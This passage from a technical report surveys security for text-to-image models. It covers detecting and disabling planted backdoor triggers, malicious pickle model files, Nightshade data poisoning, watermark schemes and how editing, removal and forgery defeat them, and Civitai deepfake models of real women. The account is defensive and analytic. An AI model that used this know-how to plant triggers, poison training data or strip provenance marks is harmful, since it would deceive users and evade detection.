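A newer detector, NDDL, learns how normal generation develops from step to step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarise the attention, the latent and the noise estimate at each step in a list of numbers, r_t. A small network trained only on harmless prompts predicts the next list, and the detector computes the error

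E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖² / d

where r̂_{t+1} is the prediction and d is the length of the list. It averages the error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average is unusually large. Taking short runs keeps a brief disturbance from disappearing in the average over the whole process.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL classified between 96.8% and 99% of prompts correctly for five kinds of backdoor. For one of these, accuracy was 99% with all three sources of information but between 58.7% and 63.5% with any one alone. The tests did not include the sentence-structure backdoor, so they don't show whether NDDL would detect it better than SET.

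Results for the same detector also vary between papers. For backdoors that edit the attention layers, T2IShield's accuracy is 85.3% in the NDDL paper but no better than 50% in the SET paper. The two papers used different prompts and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion. The lower figure fits better with the finding in *PEPPER* that T2IShield's signal is missing for these backdoors.

Most of these methods need white-box access, so customers of a hosted model can't use them. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with the finished picture instead. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture, and the program notes any requested objects that are missing and any that weren't requested. It then removes harmless parts of the prompt and generates more pictures. If the same discrepancy keeps appearing, a backdoor is the likely cause. Without this second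 stage, the method wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts. The full method wrongly flagged 15.1% on average and found 95.4% of triggered prompts. In the same comparison, the average false-positive rate was 9.3% for NaviT2I, 45.3% for T2IShield and 48.8% for UFID.

These tests use roughly equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 had a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 158 false alarms for every real detection, so a service could hardly block every flagged prompt.

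### Finding and disabling the trigger

Once T2IShield flags a prompt, it splits the prompt in half and generates a picture from each half. It keeps the half that gives a picture like the original and repeats until one word is left. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the flag as a false alarm. The method located triggers with an F1 score of 86.4%, but took about 39 seconds per prompt, nearly three times as long as generating the picture.

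Wang and colleagues then used concept erasure to disable 16 triggers they had located. UCE reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 97% to 20%, though it had no effect on three of the triggers. Refact, which edits the text encoder, reduced the rate to 1%. The researchers also measured how closely pictures from prompts with a trigger resembled those from prompts without one. The similarity score was 0.52 before the repair, 0.53 after UCE and 0.85 after Refact. UCE therefore usually removed the planted picture without restoring the one the user had asked for.

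### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can also run malicious code on the user's computer as soon as it loads, before the model generates any images. Pickle, a common format for models built with the PyTorch library, stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and some of these instructions can import and call functions.

The safetensors format avoids this by storing only a short description of the arrays, followed by the numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it is now the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face Hub. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. But the format doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights, because a backdoored text encoder consists of ordinary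 numbers.

Pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on the Hub in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure also includes older repositories, so the difference doesn't show that pickle is disappearing. Both studies cover models of all kinds, not only image models.

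The Hugging Face Hub scans uploaded files, lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. The security company JFrog also scans model files, and Hugging Face displays results from Protect AI's scanner, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation.

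False alarms make these warnings hard to use. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result on the Hub, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". PickleScan, the scanner behind these labels, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). The 706 harmless files appear to include all 21 labelled "unsafe".

Qin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to scanners that classify a function mainly by its name, although harmless and malicious files may use the same function. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's loading instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and checks what the file would do with each function. In their test, it found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test set themselves, so DITTO may do less well on kinds of malicious files they didn't think of.

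Another approach is to limit what a file can do while it loads. PyTorch's restricted loader permits only a short list of functions, but some legitimate models need functions that aren't on it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one file that the loader would refuse. Some software libraries therefore turn the restriction off. PickleBall analyses a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Users whose harmless models PickleBall rejects may well go back to the unsafe loader.

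### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can interfere with a model's training without ever touching the model. Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced *Glaze* in 2023 for artists who don't want others to fine-tune a model to imitate their style. The program slightly changes a picture x so that a model associates it with a different style. For a charcoal drawing, it might first make a copy in the style of an oil painting, x′. It then looks for a change δ that minimises

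‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖²

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. Φ is an image encoder similar to the one that the imitator's model is likely to use. People still see a charcoal drawing, but to the encoder it resembles the oil painting, and a model fine-tuned on many such pictures learns the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion and another open model on protected pictures and asking artists to judge the imitations. Their surveys included more than 1,000 artists. By the artists' ratings, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures tested. Artists are well placed to judge whether a style is recognisable, but an imitator can generate many pictures and keep the best, so an average rating probably overstates the protection.

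*Nightshade*, which Shan, Ding and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to make unauthorised scraping expensive. It changes pictures so that a model learns to connect a word with the wrong thing. A picture captioned "dog" still looks like a dog to people, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, the model starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

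Shan and colleagues tested this on a small model trained from scratch and on existing models that they trained further, including Stable Diffusion XL. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt. The damage spread to related words, and altering pictures for many concepts made the model worse in general. These experiments used far less new training data than a company needs to build a large model from scratch, so corrupting a model built that way could take many more altered pictures, especially for a common subject such as dogs.

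Researchers reported in 2024 and 2025 that people who train models can weaken this kind of protection. The developers reply that they never presented Glaze as a permanent solution, and that both tools are useful as deterrents. If unlicensed pictures are expensive to clean or risky to use, companies have more reason to pay for licences. This argument is reasonable for companies that scrape millions of pictures, but deterrence is less help to an illustrator whom one determined person wants to imitate. The illustrator can't improve the protection on copies already in circulation, and the imitator can wait for a better way to remove it.

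### Marks that survive fine-tuning

A dataset watermark is meant to provide evidence that a model was trained on particular pictures, without preventing the model from learning from them. The owner adds a faint pattern to the pictures, and if someone fine-tunes a model on them, the pattern should reappear in the model's output. Unlike a watermark that an image generator adds to its own pictures, this pattern has to survive training.

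Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, tested four such marks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used portraits, Pokémon pictures and paintings, and four methods of fine-tuning, with and without training the text encoder. The table gives the detection accuracy in per cent for two of the methods, without training the text encoder:

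| Mark | LoRA: portraits | LoRA: Pokémon | LoRA: paintings | DreamBooth: portraits | DreamBooth: Pokémon | DreamBooth: paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| WatermarkDM | 96.9 | 98.4 | 71.3 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 51.3 |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40 | 94 | 82 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| SIREN | 55.0 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 53.5 |

DiffusionShield did well throughout, and SIREN performed close to chance. Results for the other two depended heavily on the pictures and the fine-tuning method, which the owner of the pictures can't control. Only one of the four marks worked reliably across fine-tuning methods, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the marks do so seems too generous. In their results for portraits, training the text encoder made DIAGNOSIS easier to detect with all four fine-tuning methods, although they write that it makes detection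 much harder.

Someone who fine-tunes a model may mix marked pictures with unmarked ones. When only 20% to 80% of the portraits were marked, DiffusionShield was largely unaffected, DIAGNOSIS became much weaker, and WatermarkDM and SIREN no longer provided useful evidence. DiffusionShield and DIAGNOSIS still worked after added noise, blurring and JPEG compression. These results do not show that a mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

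The marks also worsened the quality of the model's output. After full fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures without training the text encoder, FID was 127 with unmarked pictures and between 201 and 304 with marked ones. A mark that people can't see in the original pictures can therefore still make them less useful for training.

The benchmark's main weakness is that it includes no detection results for models fine-tuned on unmarked pictures. Without this control, nobody can tell how often a detector would lead an owner to accuse an innocent person. The control would be especially useful for Textual Inversion, another of the fine-tuning methods. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns only a new embedding, yet DiffusionShield's accuracy was still about 99%. The embedding may be able to carry the pattern, but the detector might also respond to something that unmarked pictures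 share.

### From one model to another

Open models make this research easier because researchers can create the conditions they want to detect. They can plant a backdoor themselves, so they know which prompts should trigger it, or fine-tune the same weights once on marked images and once on clean copies. With a closed model, they usually don't know the correct answer, so they can't check a detector's output against it.

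The results still depend on the model. Against the text-encoder backdoor of Struppek and colleagues, NDDL was correct on 98.2% of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 91.2% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where its error rate was almost five times as high. Li, Liu and colleagues also had to replace the cross-attention measurements for Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it processes text and image together. BlackMirror needs only prompts and images, so unlike NDDL it could in principle work unchanged on an autoregressive model such as Nvidia's.

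Artists face a harder version of this problem because they have to protect a picture before they know which model someone will train on it. Glaze works if the imitator's image encoder responds to the change in roughly the same way as the encoder Glaze used. A different encoder may respond less, even if Glaze succeeds on Stable Diffusion. Dataset marks also have to pass through the model's encoder and decoder, so DiffusionShield, which was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, would need to be tested on FLUX.2 before a photographer could rely on it there.

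## Watermarks when anyone can run the model

A generator's watermark, unlike the dataset marks that artists use, goes into the pictures the model produces, so that a platform or newsroom can later recognise them as AI-made. A developer can write this mark into the finished pixels, build it into the weights, hide it in the starting noise or attach it to the file as signed metadata. These options differ in who needs a secret key, what a detector has to do and how easily someone who downloads the model can leave the mark out.

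### Four places for a mark

The simplest watermark is added in an extra step after generation. The original Stable Diffusion code used such a step to write the same short text into every picture. Newer schemes such as TrustMark and VINE train two neural networks together, an encoder that hides a 100-bit message in an image and a decoder that reads it back. The detector runs the decoder and counts how many bits match the expected message. A company that hosts its model can keep the encoder and the message to itself. With an open model, users need the encoder on their own computers, so anyone can write the mark or skip the step.

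Black Forest Labs signs the pictures from its hosted service, but the code for the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev] includes only an example of a pixel watermark. In the instructions for that code, Black Forest Labs (2025) calls the watermark an "option" and recommends that users also mark the file's metadata. Adding a mark by default in the official code would still reach only some users. FLUX 3 Image Klein also runs in five other programs, and each would have to add the mark separately.

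Stable Signature, which Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds the mark into the decoder that turns the latent into pixels. The developers train an extractor network to recover 48-bit messages from images even after cropping and compression. They then fine-tune the decoder until the extractor recovers one fixed message from every image the decoder produces, while a second training term keeps the images close to the original decoder's output. The publisher keeps the extractor, and users can't avoid the mark by deleting a line of code. Fernandez and colleagues detected more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

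Users can avoid the watermark by replacing the marked decoder with an unmarked one, and unmarked decoders for Stable Diffusion were already public. Later researchers also reported that further training could remove the watermark. Because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same message, the scheme works better for a company that gives each business customer a copy with a different message and can then trace a leaked copy.

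Other schemes change only the random noise that generation starts from. Tree-Ring (2023) puts concentric rings into the frequencies of this noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings in that estimate. The detector therefore needs the model's weights, and a check takes roughly as much computation as making a picture.

Gaussian Shading (2024) hides a whole message in the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion, that noise has 16,384 numbers, enough to repeat a 256-bit message 64 times. The program scrambles the repeated bits with a secret key and uses each bit to choose the sign of one number, drawing its size at random as usual. The detector inverts the picture, unscrambles the signs and takes a majority vote on each bit. Even if inversion gets only 60% of the signs right, the vote gives the correct bit about 95% of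 the time.

If the program scrambled the message identically for every picture, the same pattern of signs would recur, and someone with many pictures might notice. Pseudorandom codes are meant to prevent this. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) explains that without the key, no efficient test should be able to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even with many samples. But only people with the key can run the detector.

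Watermarks embedded in the noise suit hosted services, where the operator generates the random numbers. When a user runs a downloaded model, the user's program generates them, and ordinary random numbers carry no watermark. A publisher could release the key with the model so that honest users could watermark their pictures, but then anyone could add the watermark to any image.

Provenance metadata is attached to the image file and doesn't change the pixels. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a program writes a record of how it made the image, adds a hash of the content and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and verify the signature with a public certificate, and a chance match is practically impossible. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and some websites strip it from uploads. Users of an open model can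 also choose not to sign their images.

### Marks trained into the denoising network

AquaLoRA (2024) and SleeperMark (2025) put the mark in the denoising network, the largest part of the model, which users can't replace without losing the model itself. AquaLoRA trains a LoRA that makes the network's pictures carry a message, then merges it into the weights. It is meant for people who publish customised versions of Stable Diffusion and want to prove that a copy is theirs. The publisher keeps the network that reads the message, and can change the message without retraining the LoRA.

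Fine-tuning threatens a watermark because it changes the weights that carry it. SleeperMark tries to separate the watermark from what the model has learned about objects and styles, so that training on a new style leaves the watermark intact. It reports that its 48-bit message stayed readable after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas earlier watermarks, including AquaLoRA's, tended to fade. The tests mainly covered fine-tuning by people adapting a model for their own purposes. As with concept erasure, a watermark survives this much more easily than training meant to remove it.

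SleeperMark also works only when the prompt contains a trigger, so it is in effect a benign backdoor. A publisher who suspects a website is running a stolen copy can send the trigger and look for the message in the picture, which can help prove who made the model. Pictures from ordinary prompts carry no mark, so the scheme can't help a newsroom recognise them. A mark built into the weights to appear in every picture would help with that, but users could learn what it looks like by comparing many marked and unmarked pictures.

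### How often a match is chance

A detector rarely reads every bit correctly, so it accepts a message if enough bits match. On an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time. The probability that at least m of 48 bits match is

P(m) = Σᵢ₌ₘ⁴⁸ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. For m = 41, the sum is 87,825,941 and 2⁴⁸ is about 281 trillion, which gives 3.1 in 10 million. A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures should therefore expect about 312 false matches.

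The right-hand column of this table shows the cost of a stricter threshold, assuming that compression leaves each bit of a real mark with a 90% chance of being correct:

| Matching bits required | Chance match for one picture | False matches in a billion | Marked pictures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 48 | 0.66% | 6.6 million | over 99.9% |
| 41 of 48 | 0.000031% | 312 | 90% |
| 43 of 48 | 0.0000007% | 7 | 65% |
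| 44 of 48 | 0.00000008% | about 1 | 47% |

Suppose a million of the platform's pictures carry the mark and a billion don't. With a threshold of 41, the detector finds about 900,000 of the marked pictures, and more than 99.9% of its matches are correct. With a threshold of 33, it finds nearly all of them, but only about 13% of its matches are correct. Many research papers report detection at a 1% false-positive rate, which is close to the rate at the 33-bit threshold, so their results can look much better than a large platform could achieve.

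Checking each picture against more messages raises the chance of a false match. If a company gives each of 100,000 customers a different message and compares every picture with all of them, that chance rises from 3.1 in 10 million to about 3% at a threshold of 41 matching bits. Checking a billion pictures would then produce about 31 million false accusations. A company that wants to identify individual customers therefore needs longer messages.

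The calculation also assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A neural network may favour certain bits when it reads an unmarked picture, and Stable Signature's developers had to correct their extractor for this. A platform should therefore measure the false-positive rate on its own unmarked pictures. By the rule of three used for prohibited images, it would need to test about 10 million independent pictures without a false match to show that the rate is below 3 in 10 million.

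### Ordinary edits that erase marks

WAVES, a benchmark that An, Ding and colleagues published in 2024, tested Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and a post-generation scheme called StegaStamp. The tests covered distortions such as compression, regeneration with another generative model, and deliberate attacks on the detector. They revealed weaknesses that the schemes' developers had missed, and different schemes failed in different tests. WAVES focused mostly on what an adversary could do, but today a watermarked image is more likely to be altered by someone who only wants to edit it, for example to change the lighting.

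The developers of VINE compared eleven watermarking methods under common kinds of AI editing in 2025, and most of the marks became undetectable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, tested VINE itself, TrustMark and SleeperMark with FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editing model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it ordinary instructions and did not try to remove anything. The table shows the share of marks still detectable afterwards, at a 1% false-positive rate:

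| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | General pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 23.9% | 42.2% | 65.0% |
| TrustMark | 16.1% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SleeperMark | 17.8% | 33.9% | 75.0% |

The instructions for bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral. The general pictures got changes of style or lighting and small additions such as a butterfly, which probably explains their better results. All three marks had remained detectable after JPEG compression or blurring of the unedited pictures. The percentages are consistent with 180 edits of 30 pictures in each cell, so small differences between the schemes mean little. The overall loss, however, is much too large to be chance. At a threshold suitable for a billion pictures, even fewer marks would have been detected.

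Whether a watermark survives also depends on the editing model. After editing with DiffusionCLIP, an older editor that works directly on pixels, between 95% and 100% of the same three kinds of mark were still detectable. A developer who tested a watermark only against DiffusionCLIP might have thought it was safe from AI editing in general.

Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, give a theoretical reason for the damage. Many editors add noise to the picture's latent z₀ and then denoise it towards the requested result. The noisy latent is

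z_t = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the editor adds more of it. If m is the typical size of the mark's effect on one number in the latent, the ratio of the mark's power to the noise's power is

a · m² / (1 − a)

With m = 0.05, this ratio is 0.0025 when a = 0.5 and 0.0003 when a = 0.1. Denoising then weakens the watermark further, because developers train the network to remove anything that looks like noise, as an invisible watermark does almost by design.

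A decoder can still read some of the mark after moderate edits, because it combines thousands of numbers. Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the mark becomes indistinguishable from the noise as the ratio approaches zero is therefore too hasty for such edits. If a 48-bit message is spread evenly over 16,384 numbers, each bit uses about 341 of them. An ideal decoder would read 82% of the bits correctly at a = 0.5 and 62% at a = 0.1, compared with 50% by chance. An average of 82% is about 39 of 48 bits, enough to pass the 33-bit threshold but not the 41-bit one. Wu and colleagues measured a similar range of bit accuracies after editing, between 57% and 84%, although their editor works somewhat differently.

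A better decoder might seem to be the answer. Wu and colleagues retrained the VINE and TrustMark decoders on as many as 3,200 edited bedroom pictures, but the new decoders found only 15.0% to 23.3% of the marks in other edits, about the same as before. They explain this with a result from information theory. If an edited picture contains I bits of information about a random message of B bits, the probability of reading the whole message wrongly is at least

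1 − (I + 1) / B

If an edit left 11 bits of information about a 48-bit message, for example, any decoder would fail to recover the full message at least 75% of the time. Detecting the watermark is easier because it doesn't require the full message. The failed retraining doesn't prove that the information was gone, because the decoders had seen edits of only 50 different pictures and memorised them. The failure does suggest that more training of this kind won't solve the problem.

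### Editors that keep the mark

Wu and colleagues instead fine-tune the editor. Their method, SafeMark, minimises both the difference between the fine-tuned and original editors' outputs and a penalty for each message bit that the decoder reads wrongly. For FLUX.1 Kontext, they trained a LoRA with 26.1 million parameters and used it only in the last 6 of 28 steps. By then the layout of the picture is fixed, so the LoRA changes only fine detail. When they used it in all the steps, the pictures matched the requested edit less closely.

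Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100% in all nine combinations of watermark and picture type. Two controls showed that the editor had learned to keep whatever message was in the input, rather than stamp the training message on every picture. Unmarked pictures still came out unmarked in at least 98.9% of cases. When the input carried a new random message, the decoder recovered between 92% and 99% of that message's bits from the edited picture.

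The pictures lost little quality, though TrustMark and SleeperMark softened brush strokes and rain somewhat. Most marks also survived later compression, but strong JPEG compression lowered SleeperMark's detection rate to 84.8%, from 98.9% for unedited pictures.

SafeMark makes most sense for a company that runs an editing service. The company needs access to a scheme's decoder during training but doesn't need the message or the secret encoder afterwards. It has to train for each watermark it wants to preserve, and there would be many if the web were full of different schemes. People who download FLUX.1 Kontext can keep using the original version, so edits will continue to remove watermarks by accident unless the publishers of open editors build SafeMark in. Even then, users could leave out the LoRA.

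### Traces left by removal

Researchers proved in 2023 that someone who can make small random changes to a picture and judge whether it still looks good can eventually remove any strong watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that removing the watermark need not restore deniability, because removal may leave its own traces.

Researchers trained a separate detector for each of six published watermark-removal methods. At a target of 1% false positives, each detector recognised at least 99% of the pictures its method had processed. The researchers then checked 750 outputs from five of the methods. By their published counts, 317 had lost the watermark and stayed within a set limit on visible change, the two usual criteria for successful removal. Only one of the 317 also passed as an ordinary picture.

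The detectors seem to recognise processing rather than the loss of a mark. One method removed the mark from only 1.1% of pictures, but the detector for that method recognised 99.8% of its outputs. Light, harmless versions of the same processing set off the detectors in 0.4% to 4% of cases. Goonatilake and Ateniese did not test harmless processing as strong as the removal methods, so the detectors might flag a heavy but harmless AI edit as removal.

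Each detector was also trained on examples of the method it was meant to detect, which an investigator facing a new method wouldn't have. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced detection to 70% for the method studied most closely. A theoretical construction in the same paper shows that a remover could in principle leave no trace, so the detectors' present advantage may not last.

At a 1% false-positive rate, screening a billion ordinary uploads would produce 10 million false alarms. So trace detection is more useful for examining one disputed picture, alongside other evidence, than for screening a platform.

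### Forged marks

The chance of 3 in 10 million applies only to accidents. Someone can also deliberately put a company's mark on a picture that its model didn't make, perhaps to discredit a genuine photograph. This takes no special access with the original Stable Diffusion watermark, because the message and the program that writes it are public. Openly releasing a model that marks its own pictures also gives everyone a tool for writing that mark. Secret keys help but don't guarantee protection. In 2025 researchers reported forging some marks in the starting noise, including Gaussian Shading's, without the key.

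Forgery limits how openly a company can offer detection. A public detector lets journalists check pictures, but it also lets a forger test attempts until one passes. If the company keeps the detector private, outsiders have to trust its answers. For a hosted service, the best compromise is probably to let people submit pictures to the company's server and limit the number of checks. A company that releases an open model with its key can't limit checks this way.

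Editing tools that preserve watermarks create a related problem. In SafeMark's tests, VINE and TrustMark messages on real photographs survived even when the tool replaced the whole scene. This is useful if the mark means "AI was involved". But if a news agency used the mark to mean "our photographer took this", the edited picture would still carry that label, which would now be false. The tool would then need to add its own mark or remove the agency's.

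Signed metadata is much harder to forge because a forger would need the private key. However, anyone can create a certificate and sign a false record with it, so checkers also need a list of signers they trust. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* that general C2PA tools may label signatures from the French AI company Mistral "untrusted", even though they can be valid, because Mistral isn't on the coalition's list. A valid signature identifies the signer, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe them.

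### Mistral's tools and Microsoft Paint

Mistral introduced its marking tools on 2 December 2026, as a transition period in EU law ended. *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes two independent layers, a statistical watermark in the tokens a model generates and C2PA metadata on files. The watermark is for text and synthetic speech, not images. According to Cornelißen, an outside supplier generates and marks the images for Mistral's products. Mistral's file signatures, which cover formats such as PNG and JPEG, record that AI was involved, who signed and when, but not the user's name or prompt.

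Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's assistant, and off by default for developers who use Mistral's API. People who run Mistral's open models themselves can add the marks with their own certificates and keys. Mistral released its watermarking code in the summer, working with open-source developers. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, adds the mark, so the weights contain no trace of it. Mistral has made marking easy for self-hosters who want it or need it to comply with the law, but it can't make anyone switch it on.

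Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked text at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The method might be relevant to image models that generate tokens, such as Nvidia's. A detector for images would first have to turn the pixels back into the tokens the model generated, and compression or editing could change many of those tokens.

Microsoft Paint also generates pictures on the user's computer, but watermarks all of them. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, analysed the Windows software in August. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, Paint sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the checked prompt with a unique 128-bit identifier. A local version of Stable Diffusion generates the picture, and Paint writes the identifier invisibly into the pixels. If the watermarking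 fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture. The setting for Paint's visible AI logo does not affect the invisible watermark.

Paint also adds C2PA metadata, and Li found that it saves AI-generated pictures only in formats that preserve this metadata. Microsoft can enforce this because it controls the program around the model. Pictures made with Stable Diffusion in other software get no such identifier. Paint's design also poses a privacy risk, because Microsoft could trace a picture back to the request that produced it if it stores the identifiers with the prompts or accounts. Li's analysis of the software can't show what the servers keep.

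### Reading a result

If a detector with a strict threshold finds a mark, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. The picture, or an earlier version of it, probably passed through a tool that writes that mark. The mark doesn't show how much of the picture the tool made, since someone may have used the tool only to remove a lamp post from a real photograph. If the key is public, the match is weak evidence of where the picture came from, however many bits agree.

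Finding no mark is weaker evidence than finding one, because the detector may not cover the scheme that was used, and no single check currently covers every scheme. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, notes that fact-checkers must upload a picture by hand to each AI provider's system (IPTC, 2026). Trying more detectors also produces more false matches. With 20 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, about 18% of unmarked pictures would match at least one.

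Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated. If 40% of the AI-generated pictures originally had a watermark, and 70% of those watermarks are still readable, the newsroom's detectors will find 140. Of the other 860 pictures, 360 are AI-generated. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 42%. The drop would be even smaller where most people use open models without watermarking.

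## Modified models on sharing platforms

Model-sharing sites, or hubs, can act earlier than watermarks, which help only once someone has made a picture. They can do this because many people who modify an open-weight model publish the result on a hub. The best-known hub for modified image models is Civitai, an American site that opened in November 2022. Hugging Face also hosts many. Many derivative models add a drawing style or a fictional character. Others produce pictures of a particular real person, usually with no sign that the person agreed.

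### How many models depict real people

The most detailed count comes from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which used only metadata, such as names, tags, descriptions and download counts. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures.

By the end of December 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models on Civitai as "celebrity", and users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinić (2026) collected data on more than 230,000 Civitai models for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, so the tagged models were probably around 15% of the site.

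A few uploaders were very active. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a tagged model, half had uploaded only one, but one had uploaded 975. Downloads were more spread out, and the 100 most popular models accounted for about 10% of the total. Some models depicted people who were not widely known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models target women, comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues collected 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the two hubs, leaving out those with few downloads. They read the names and descriptions to decide which models depicted an identifiable person:

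| Base model and hub | Models examined | Depicting real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

The third column adds up to 2,081 models, two fewer than the total in the paper, and about 96% of them depicted women. The share is probably similar in the larger collection. Among the 34,439 tagged models, 6,883 also had the tag "female" and only 99 had "male". Of the 100 most downloaded of these, 97 depicted women.

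Flux had been available for only five months when the study's data ended. In December 2024, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample depicted real people. People who make such LoRAs evidently switch quickly to a better base model, so the safeguards in a new release matter even though older models remain available.

### What metadata can and cannot show

The Oxford figures show that tens of thousands of these models were easy to download and that many people wanted them. They don't measure how many pictures people made, since one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, and the same person may download several models out of curiosity.

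Metadata is also a poor guide to how many of the pictures were sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "celebrity" models "sexy", but fewer than 0.4% "nude" or "nsfw" ("not safe for work", the usual label for explicit material). Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of innocent use, though a "sexy" tag doesn't prove abuse. The counts also leave out untagged models and privately shared ones.

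Images from an online forum give more direct evidence of use. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts for 41 days from a forum where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos. A commercial classifier attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 15.3% to Flux. These percentages are estimates, but open-weight models clearly produced a large share of the fully synthetic images.

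The forum study also suggests that hub metadata misses many of the victims. Nearly all the sexual models of particular people that forum users shared depicted female celebrities, but 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who weren't public figures. The classifier that separated the two groups was right on 88 of 100 test images, so private people may not have been the majority, but they were certainly a large share. Current tools can alter a single photograph, so abuse of a classmate or colleague may leave no trace on a hub.

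### Paid requests on Civitai

Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected the 4,847 requests publicly available from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 (6.7%) were for deepfakes, defined in the paper as depictions of identifiable real people, sexual or not, and 289 of those 323 were for deepfakes of women.

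Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that 86% of these requests were for a LoRA rather than a picture. A LoRA can produce any number of pictures, and other users may be able to download it.

Ghosh and colleagues classed 24 of the 323 requests as explicit, which is probably an undercount. They used a language model to find candidates and had a person check them. The language model would not process very explicit images, so for requests that Civitai had rated explicit, they gave it only the title and description. The model could therefore have missed requests that identified their subject only in an example picture.

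Civitai was supposed to show a notice on requests involving a real person, limiting them to non-sexual images and non-commercial use, with instructions for the person depicted to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but on only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones, where the possible harm was greatest. With so few explicit requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 76%, but even the upper end is below the rate for non-explicit requests. Even when the notice appeared, it was a weak safeguard because it relied on the person depicted finding the page.

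In August 2024 Civitai banned all requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued, and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Biometric Update, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in February 2026 that requests and responses were still available.

### Civitai's ban and what happened to the models

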